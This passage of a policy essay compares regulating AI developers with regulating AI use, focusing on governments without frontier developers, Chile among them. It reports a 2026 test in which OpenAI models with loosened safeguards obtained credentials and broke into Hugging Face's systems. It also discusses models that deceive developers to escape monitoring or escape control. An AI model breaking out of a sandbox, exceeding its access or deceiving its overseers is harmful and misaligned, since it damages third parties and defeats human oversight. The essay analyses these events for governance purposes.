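# Regulating AI developers or AI use, and the options of governments without frontier developers

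## Who builds frontier models, who uses them, and which governments can reach them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. A few firms, almost all of them in the United States and China, train frontier models, and people use them nearly everywhere. A government can apply rules to the firms that build the models (developers), to the organisations that use them (deployers), or to entry into the national market. Most governments have direct authority only over use and market entry, because no frontier developer is based in their territory.

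AI model development is concentrated in a few countries. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* credits the United States with 50 of the notable models of 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. "Notable" is a looser label than "frontier", since a model can earn it through citations or historical interest, so these counts overstate the role at the frontier of the countries at the bottom of the list. Computing power is even more concentrated. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

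### From training to a hospital ward

Suppose a company in California trains a model, a software firm in Singapore builds it into a tool that summarises patients' records, and a hospital in Santiago, Chile, buys the tool. Three governments have some authority over what happens to the patient, each at a different stage.

To train a model, the developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. The developer chooses the data, the amount of computing and the safety tuning. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that every product built on the model inherits the capabilities it gained in training, and that nobody can see all of them from any single product. They give the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and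 safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and if it can, the images can appear wherever the model is used.

The United States and California have authority over the developer and can also influence it through its suppliers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies these suppliers as data providers, chip makers and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. It notes that the largest cloud companies are based in the United States and can cut off a customer at once. The United States has only partial control over chips, because the supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips. Chile has no control over the developer or these suppliers.

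The next stage is internal use, in which the developer runs the model to test it or to do its own work before anyone outside has access. Harm can already occur at this stage, as in a case OpenAI reported in July 2026. It had loosened the safeguards on some of its strongest models and was testing them in an environment it believed was sealed. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw, and broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. No customer was involved, so a rule about how hospitals use AI would not have applied. The developer's home government has authority over such tests, and in principle so does the government of any country where the damage occurs.

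Developers release a model, or make it available to others, in two main ways. With paid access, customers send requests over the internet to a model that stays on machines the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, change the model or withdraw it. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run it independently. Paid access through a programming interface was the most common form in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted, and unrestricted open weights were second.

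The Paris firm Mistral does both, selling access to its Large 4 model and publishing the weights. During the preview in October 2026, it monitored access and automatically blocked malicious requests, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. The published version runs on four to eight high-end chips, which a hospital group or a ministry could own. Pierre Stock, a Mistral executive, told the outlet that cutting off access becomes much harder once copies of the weights are all over the internet. That protects the hospital in Santiago from losing its tool, but it also means that neither Mistral nor the French government could recall the model if it proved dangerous. Anyone with the weights can also try to train away the model's safeguards.

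Home governments can also intervene in the release of models. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic, a leading American developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts.

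The software firm in Singapore then chooses the model, writes its standing instructions, perhaps connects it to a medical database, and decides what the tool shows a doctor. It may also fine-tune the model (train it further on the firm's own data). Singapore has authority over the firm, and Chile can set conditions for selling the product to Chilean hospitals. Some changes to the model are so substantial that the firm starts to look like a developer itself. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, would treat a company as a developer if it removes safety features or fine-tunes on biased data, but not if it only does routine fine-tuning. One company can also hold both roles from the outset. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and sells ChatGPT, the product built on them.

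Finally, the hospital decides whether to buy the tool, which patients to use it for, and whether a doctor must check each summary. Chile has the most authority at this stage, through its health regulators, courts and public spending. This is also where regulators can see most clearly what goes wrong. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that an agency can set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic tool and check it against real results, and that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires reports when medical devices harm patients. Chilean officials could quickly order the hospital to stop using the tool, but they could not inspect the training run in California to find out why it failed.

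### Two meanings of "deployment"

Writers on AI policy use "deployment" for both a developer's release of a model and a customer's use of it. Curl and Rozenshtein use it both ways in one paper, where "pre-deployment testing" means testing before the developer's release and "application deployers" are the companies that turn models into products. Woodward and Rogoyski also apply the word to OpenAI's handling of its own unreleased models in the July test.

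"Deployment" can mean release or use, and the meaning determines who has a legal duty. A law that requires testing "before deployment" binds a developer in California if the word means release, but a hospital in Santiago if it means use. The slogan "regulate deployment, not development" is ambiguous in the same way. People may take it to mean leaving developers alone, or letting them train what they like but inspecting the result before the public gets it. The plainer words "release" and "use" avoid this ambiguity.

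### What a government can do to a foreign firm

Lawyers call a state's legal authority its jurisdiction and divide it into separate powers, some of which a state may have without the others. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) distinguishes the power to make a rule, the power to judge a case under it, and the power to enforce it, either by compelling people to comply or by punishing them if they don't.

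A state needs some connection to the conduct before it may make a rule about it. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, lists the usual grounds:

- territory: conduct, people and property inside the country;
- effects: conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect inside the country;
- nationality: what the state's own nationals do, at home or abroad;
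- security: certain conduct by foreigners abroad that is directed against the state's security or a few similar interests.

The institute's fourth Restatement is a little narrower on effects. In the extract in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, an open law casebook, the conduct must actually have a substantial effect, and the provision no longer mentions an intended effect. Claims over conduct abroad were once exceptional but have become common, according to the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), partly because people cross borders more and partly because there are more multinational companies.

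For AI, the effects ground matters most. If a model made in California injures patients in Santiago, Chile has a respectable basis for a rule that binds the Californian firm, and a Chilean court may be able to hear the case. Enforcing the rule is harder, because Chilean officials cannot search an office or seize a bank account in California without American consent. They need the firm to have people or property in Chile, or help from an authority abroad. Hacker and colleagues argue that small states can usually reach neither the people responsible nor the firm's assets, even when international law lets them legislate. Chile can more easily enforce rules against a hospital that uses the model, because the hospital's building, bank account and licence are all in Chile.

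The developer's home government can make a rule, judge a breach and collect the fine, because the developer's staff, machines and money are mostly on its territory and the firm is its national.

### Which governments have no frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues base their definition on this difference in reach. They call a jurisdiction an "AI middle power" if it hosts no frontier developer but still matters because of its market, regional influence or rule-making. Other writers reserve the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues go by a country's position in the industry rather than its wealth, because the narrower definition would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the more demanding rules for developers.

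They chose the twenty jurisdictions whose rules they map by testing whether each hosts a frontier developer. A jurisdiction hosts none if, as of 30 July 2026, published third-party estimates showed no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. The bill sets that threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a crude proxy for capability, but outsiders can estimate it when a developer discloses little else.

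France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates available in July put both companies below the frontier threshold. Mistral has since released a much larger model, so France's classification needs to be reassessed.

Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Sixty days on 4,000 chips is about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, so to reach 10²⁶ operations, each chip would have had to sustain about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. That is roughly a Blackwell chip's rated maximum in eight-bit arithmetic, and training runs normally sustain less than half the rated maximum. At 40 per cent, the run would have used about 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

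An estimate from model size and training data gives the same result. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Large 4 has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion at a time. It would have needed some 340 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, whereas Stanford HAI puts the training sets of leading models in the tens of trillions. Mistral also added three weeks of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, between the preview and the release of the weights. On the same number of chips, that would raise the hardware estimate by about a third, but the estimate would have to more than double to reach the threshold. These are rough calculations from the company's own disclosures, not the third-party estimate that the test requires, but the margin is wide enough that Large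 4 very probably does not change France's status under the test.

Mistral's Large 4 is among the best open-weight models, but it does not appear to be among the best models overall. Journal du Net reports that at the preview it trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a software engineering test but tripled that model's score on a set of legal tasks. With the final version, Mistral published blind comparisons of code in which graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 78 per cent of cases.

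A fixed compute threshold will not stay a good marker of the frontier for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, from the American firm xAI, in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A French or Canadian firm could soon cross the threshold and still be well behind the leaders. The threshold also matters less for legal reach than it seems to. France can already make and enforce rules for Mistral because the company's headquarters are in Paris, but it does not have the same power over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

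Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, has its main offices in London but belongs to Google, an American company. Schwab and colleagues include the United Kingdom in their sample, which makes sense only if DeepMind's models count as Google's. Stanford HAI likewise credits DeepMind's research to Google in its tally of organisations. Because the laboratory has staff and premises in London, Parliament could impose duties on the work done there, and British courts could enforce them. Britain would have less power over the parent company's decisions about what to train and when to release it, or over any work that Google moved to California.

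### Developer countries and deployer countries

In December 2024, Hacker and colleagues proposed extending the distinction between developers and deployers from companies to countries. Developer states are home to the firms that train the most powerful models. Deployer states have firms and public bodies that adapt and use those models. They counted perhaps two to four genuine developer states and many deployer states. Other countries fall in between because they have important intermediaries, or firms that modify models heavily enough to count as developers. France, Canada and Britain fit better on a scale between the two categories than in either one.

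A deployer state may write rules for foreign developers, but it can count on compliance only from companies and institutions on its own soil. Hacker and colleagues therefore recommend that it regulate those first and work with other states to set standards for foreign developers. Woodward and Rogoyski divide countries in much the same way, into "producer" and "dependent" states, but focus on supply, meaning what a producer's government can withhold. Chile is both a deployer and a dependent state. It can tell its hospitals how to use a model, but it cannot ensure that they will still have access to it next year.

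There are six main positions on where rules should attach and what governments in Chile's position should do:

- Regulate the developer, because training and safety tuning settle what a model can do before any customer touches it.
- Regulate use, because harm depends on the setting, and every government already has authority over its own hospitals, banks and employers.
- Reach foreign developers through the market, by making them meet conditions before they may offer a model in the country.
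- Invest public money in domestic models, computing power and skills, so that less depends on firms and governments abroad.
- Use public purchasing, above all for defence, to write into contracts what a statute could not impose on a foreign firm.
- Bargain with the host governments and the developers, alone or jointly with other countries, for secure access and a say over safety.

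## The case for regulating the developer

The hospital in Santiago cannot retrain the model inside its record-summarising tool. If the model tends to invent drug doses, every other product built on it may have the same fault, and only the developer can correct it in the model itself. A rule that requires the developer to test for such faults before release protects people in every country where companies sell those products.

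Regulating the developer matters even more when users cannot see a model's faults. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is most concerned with dangerous traits that models pick up during training, such as a tendency to deceive. A doctor using such a model is unlikely to notice the trait, and a rule about how doctors use the model is little help if it is deceiving them. Legislators who regulate use would also have to foresee the main dangers of each use, and people keep finding new uses for general-purpose models.

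A regulator would also have few developers to oversee. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that America has five to ten frontier developers, whose systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build. A regulator with a small technical staff can get to know ten companies, but not every bank, clinic and employer that uses AI. Their cautionary example is House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and all business users except small ones write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to services or jobs. The bill also covered small choices leading up to a decision, so a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm picks who sees the advertisement. HB 1709 was unusually broad, and a rule confined to final decisions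 on loans or jobs would cost businesses much less, but the regulator would still have to deal with thousands of organisations.

Some harm happens before a model has any customers, as in OpenAI's July test. In November 2026, California sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A thief could also copy a model's weights before release. To make a developer guard against either danger in advance, a government needs rules on how the company builds, tests and stores its models.

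### Defining a frontier model by training compute

A legislature that wants to regulate frontier developers must first define them. A model-based rule identifies them by a property of their models, usually the amount of compute used to train them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and many American bills have since used the same figure.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains the appeal of using training compute to define frontier models. Developers can measure it, regulators can verify it, and it tends to rise with a model's capabilities. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

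The estimate is simple enough to do by hand, with the same rule of thumb that gave the figure for Mistral's Large 4. Of the six operations per parameter and token, two run the token through the model and four work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. As a formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need:

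6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but only about a quarter of the American threshold of 10²⁶. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens, or train a model four times as large on the same data.

The formula covers only the main training run. Developers then train the model further, using reinforcement learning and other methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates from 2025 that this later stage took 10 to 20 per cent of all training compute. At 20 per cent, the total in the example rises to 3 × 10²⁵, still well short of 10²⁶.

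Senate Bill 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The bill went through two quite different definitions of the models it covered. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The performance test would have covered efficient models that needed less compute.

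Critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly replaced the performance test with a cost test. To be covered, a newly trained model now had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost test kept the law from covering a growing number of ordinary models as computing became cheaper.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of its most disputed provisions would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found no such duty in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

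### Covering the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that SB 1047 was outdated almost immediately. OpenAI released o1 in the month of the veto, along with a much smaller version called o1-mini. It had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

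Reasoning models perform better when they have more time to reason at inference, the stage when a trained model answers questions. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses roughly a hundred times as much compute per answer as one that writes 1,000, and it will often do better on a hard problem. Its training compute stays the same, so a threshold based on training compute misses the improvement. Such a threshold also misses the improvement when a developer has hundreds of small models work together on a task.

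Training compute is also harder to count than the formula suggests. Developers use existing models to write training data, and a legislature would have to decide whether to include the compute used to produce it. It would also have to decide whether to count repeated work when a training run fails and restarts from a saved point. If a model keeps learning after release, ordinary use might count as training. A covered model might also design a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold.

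Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer all these questions, but expect states to answer them differently. One state's law might then cover a model that another state's law does not. Developers would also have a reason to keep their totals just under the threshold, and regulators would have to audit training runs to catch them.

The threshold probably catches the leading firms now, but Ball and Ramakrishnan also foresaw that a fixed threshold would eventually cover too many models. Regulators would then spread their few experts across companies well behind the frontier.

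A legislature could instead regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability or tendency. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that this would give developers a reason not to test for one, since a company that never tested whether its model could deceive people would never trigger the law. The problem is serious because the public depends on developers' own tests for much of what it knows about these models.

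Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument for regulating the developer is that some risks do not come from any particular model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign state steals it. An employee might sabotage safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee that oversees them. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly autonomous model with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, working with a much weaker model that has it. A regulator who assessed only the stronger model would miss the danger.

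Supporters of regulating the developer compare frontier developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. Frontier models are more like the bank's products, since developers keep changing and running them after release.

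Regulating the company also makes it less important to define what counts as a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine models, so lawmakers who require a report on each new model must decide how much change makes a model new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer could report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running. It would report separately on any major decision in between, whether or not it called the result a new model.

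This rule is entity-based, meaning it applies because of a property of the firm. The proposal's sample trigger covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must be on advanced models that are trained on broad data and intended to reason about as well as a typical human, or better, across many tasks. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and legislators could choose a different amount or count only spending on computing.

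Under a trigger based on research spending, regulators would still have to decide which salaries, chips and failed experiments count as frontier research. But companies already keep accounts, and auditors know how to check them. A developer that spends several billion dollars would be covered however regulators treated the doubtful items.

### Restructured firms and small firms

A developer might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already addresses this kind of avoidance. Banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies, and labour law can treat businesses that are separate on paper as one employer. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt to split one up would be easy to spot. This reply is convincing, and a statute can help by counting the combined spending of all companies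 under common control.

Small firms with dangerous models are a harder problem. If a model well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would miss a small firm that built one. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They would still want special rules for the leading firms, whose newest models would bring their own risks.

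They also consider separate rules for smaller developers, which would work only while there were few such developers. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attack. That would limit the damage from dangerous models but would not regulate the developers of those models.

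A compute threshold has the same gap. Mistral very probably trained Large 4 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a law with that threshold would not require the company to find out whether the model is dangerous.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws regulating frontier developers. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended final version in March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July with Senate Bill 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the bill passed despite strong opposition from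 the Trump administration, which wants federal law to override such laws.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same thresholds as the California statute, available in an unofficial copy as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

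The result is a mixture of the model-based and entity-based approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step, but they measured developers by research spending. Revenue is a poorer guide, because a start-up could raise billions of dollars, spend them on training and still have too little revenue to count as large.

Most of the duties fall on large developers. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and protect unreleased weights. The framework must also cover risks from internal use. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, unless they arrange another schedule.

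The laws focus on catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice would not qualify.

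All frontier developers must publish a basic report by the time they release a new model. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in it and say how far they involved outside evaluators. These duties apply at release because the statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or injury and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The ordinary deadlines differ by state, but all three require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

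| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year for large developers |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
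| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These laws mainly hold developers to their own promises. The California legislature noted that the leading companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently. A large developer can now face a fine for failing to follow its framework. But none of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk or requires an official to approve a model before release. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

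The fines are small, since $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million. The penalty clauses for frameworks, false statements and incident reports also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not risk a fine under them. Developers may worry more about bad publicity, or a lawsuit under another law, than about these fines.

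Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers report. Its auditors must have technical expertise, see unredacted documents and have no financial stake in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditors' report. Legislators in New York and California considered similar requirements but removed them, and CSIS records fierce opposition to the one in New York. The public will learn from an Illinois audit whether a developer followed the law and its own procedures, but the auditor does not have to judge whether the model is safe.

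New York has put more effort into enforcement. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a registration portal and that its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. A research centre at Binghamton University will help it by independently evaluating advanced systems and reviewing company frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

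Because California's thresholds may go out of date, its Department of Technology must recommend each year from 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, considering whether outsiders can verify who is covered. But only the legislature can change them. SB 53 also includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation, the gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan could not close.

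### What governments elsewhere can get from these laws

California can enforce SB 53 because OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers have their headquarters there. New York and Illinois use a wider test. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, and Illinois requires large developers to register before doing any of these things there. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states' similar rules amount to a national standard in practice.

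Chile would not gain New York's power over developers by copying the RAISE Act word for word. A developer with no staff or assets in Chile could ignore a demand for its framework or incident reports if it decided the Chilean market was too small to justify complying.

Chile still benefits from what developers publish under the American laws. Its officials can read the frameworks and release reports, and from 2028 they should be able to read the redacted Illinois audits. The definition of a catastrophe also has no geographical limit, so developers must consider deaths in Chile as well as in the United States.

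Incident reports and assessments of internal use are confidential. California and Illinois may pass incident reports to their legislatures and governors, the federal government and state agencies, but their laws do not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign regulator, but it does not have to. Chile therefore has no right to see a report, even one about a model used in its hospitals.

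## The case for regulating use

Chile can require a hospital in Santiago to have a doctor check every AI summary before anyone acts on it, but it cannot make a Californian developer hand over an incident report. Some writers think all governments, including that of the United States, should concentrate on regulating how AI is used. Others give similar advice only to governments without a frontier developer, because those governments have little power over anything else.

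### The same model in different settings

A detail invented by an AI model is harmless in a short story but could kill a patient if it appears in a medical record. Supporters of regulating use therefore argue that the law should govern the use of AI in medical records, rather than the model itself. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to computers. No single law governs how companies build computers, but the law still punishes people who use them to commit crimes and companies that use them to harm consumers. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter rules on them, but researchers without that interest have reached similar conclusions.

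The importance of the setting is also an argument against compute thresholds. A small model that ranks welfare claims can do more damage than a huge one that drafts emails. Tech Policy Press's *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* recommends that American states judge the proposed use instead, partly by whether the model's training data suit it. The hospital in Santiago could sensibly ask about the training data, but only the developer knows whether they are suitable.

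Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want to regulate the largest developers as companies, don't present their proposal as the only way to regulate AI. It leaves out systems that perform one specific task, and rules about use are an obvious way to cover those.

Rules on use can also rely on officials who already know hospitals, banks or schools. *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation*, another Tech Policy Press essay, gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Congress passed it in 1996, long before hospitals had language models, yet it has shaped how AI tools handle patients' data. Congress did not have to define AI, and a new kind of model will not make the law obsolete. But HIPAA is mainly about privacy and security, so an AI tool that complies with it could still write a summary with the wrong dose.

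Older laws may also assume a simpler product than generative AI. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) finds that generative AI departs from the assumptions behind existing rules in how developers train it, what it produces and how many companies contribute to the final product. For example, a hospital that buys a tool built on another company's general-purpose model knows much less about the model's data and purpose than a bank knows about a loan-scoring system it trained on its own past loans. The paper still recommends rules that target use cases and their impact, with technical proxies used sparingly. That supports regulating use, but applying the old laws unchanged would not be enough.

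Supporters of use rules also doubt that anyone can test a general-purpose model properly before release. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that a regulator would have to foresee every harmful task, setting and tool the model might use, including tools invented after the model passed its tests. It proposes evaluating models continuously in real use, and compares this to how governments regulate driving and medicine. But doctors must also pass exams before they may practise, so the comparison also supports testing models before release.

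### Research and published weights

Another argument for regulating use, as Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise it, is that developers could try new methods without applying for licences or working through a complicated set of technical standards.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made a stronger version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that because a general-purpose model can attempt nearly any problem, nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm, just as no manufacturer could guarantee this of a computer or a pen. If a law demanded that guarantee, a developer could comply only by keeping the model's weights private and selling its answers through a tightly controlled service such as ChatGPT. A few companies would then have full use of the best models and decide what everyone else could buy. Howard also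 warned that legislators might be unable to undo these effects.

In a later passage, which Willison (2024) reproduced, Howard argued that if the creators of general-purpose tools were liable for whatever users did with them, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to create them. He proposed regulating AI in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, where it could do the most harm.

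Howard's objection is strong against any law that makes developers guarantee safety or pay for every misuse. It is much weaker against the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which make developers assess and report risks but do not ban open weights. The comparison with a pen is also less convincing now, because OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, which a pen cannot do.

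Published weights also make rules on use harder to enforce. Chile can order the hospital in Santiago to stop using an open-weight model, but a fraudster who runs the same model at home has no reason to tell a regulator. Fraud is still a crime, but the police usually hear of it after someone has lost money. A government needs defences against people who hide what they are doing, such as better identity checks at banks and faster fixes for faulty software, which work whichever model those people use.

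### The cost to small users

Use rules can burden a great many organisations, as Texas's HB 1709 would have done. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Dean Ball quotes an opponent who calls the idea that technologies should be regulated only by use or risk a dogma. The opponent thinks this approach sounds friendly to markets but often leads to much broader laws.

Colorado's Senate Bill 205, passed in 2024, shows how that can happen. It was the first of a group of American bills against "algorithmic discrimination", or unfair treatment of people by automated systems, and legislators introduced similar bills in at least six other states. R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* objects that the law required compliance work in advance from businesses that merely use AI products, as well as from developers. R Street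 is a free-market think tank that dislikes most such laws, but it is right about who has to do the work.

Suppose a law required 20,000 clinics to each write a $5,000 impact assessment for the same AI tool. The clinics would spend $100 million in total, mostly on answering the same questions about the same model. The developer could test the model once, probably for much less, and send every clinic the results. These figures are illustrative, but some duplication is likely whenever the fault lies in the model rather than in how a particular clinic uses it.

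Perault's version of a use rule avoids most of this cost because it punishes harmful conduct and requires no assessment beforehand, but it applies only after someone has been harmed. Colorado tried to prevent the harm, and prevention costs money even at businesses where nothing would have gone wrong. Howard's list of high-risk areas is a reasonable compromise because it would spare a corner shop that uses a chatbot, though not a small clinic.

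### Leicht's advice to governments without frontier developers

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reaches a similar position for different reasons. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) addresses the researchers, funders and campaigners who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. In his view, they have treated countries without frontier developers mainly as a means of changing what American and Chinese companies build. They have promoted safety laws in Europe, lobbied governments to put pressure on Washington, and sought signatures for a treaty. Leicht argues that this approach fails, provokes a backlash and uses up influence that these countries need for other things.

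Leicht anticipates the reply that a law in Europe or Britain regulates only entry to that market. If a developer cannot afford to leave the market, or to build a separate model for it, it has to change the model everyone gets. He therefore counts such a law as a rule on development, and thinks many of its supporters want it to have that effect.

Leicht's first claim is that outside pressure no longer works. A government can most easily use its market to influence foreign companies the first time it tries, while officials are quietly settling the details and few politicians are paying attention. Leicht thinks the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, may have succeeded this way. AI now gets too much attention for this to work again, and the US government watches closely who regulates its companies. Leicht praises the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose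 models, but expects any developer that finds it burdensome to ask Washington for help. He also doubts that the public learns much more from the chapter than from California's SB 53.

Leicht is even more pessimistic about treaties, because he sees no way an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. He credits two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, with being honest about what real leverage would take. Under their plan, a coalition of middle powers would threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. Leicht calls this impossible to sell, since every member would be richly rewarded for deserting the coalition.

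Leicht's claim about a backlash has less support. He reports that American safety advocates often have to deny that they want to import European regulation, and argues that open talk of constraining the United States from abroad has made even modest treaties harder to reach. He names no American bill that failed for this reason. New York and Illinois both completed their frontier AI laws after his essay appeared, and Illinois did so despite the Trump administration's opposition. An association with European regulation may hurt safety proposals more in Washington than in state capitals.

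The argument about influence is easier to accept. A country like Chile has limited influence over the United States, and using it to seek a safety rule that benefits the whole world leaves less for the country's own needs. Leicht adds that safety advocates lose credibility at home when they ask their government to do this. Many have hesitated to support new European computing centres, for example, because they feared adding another competitor to the AI race.

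He would have them work on three problems instead:

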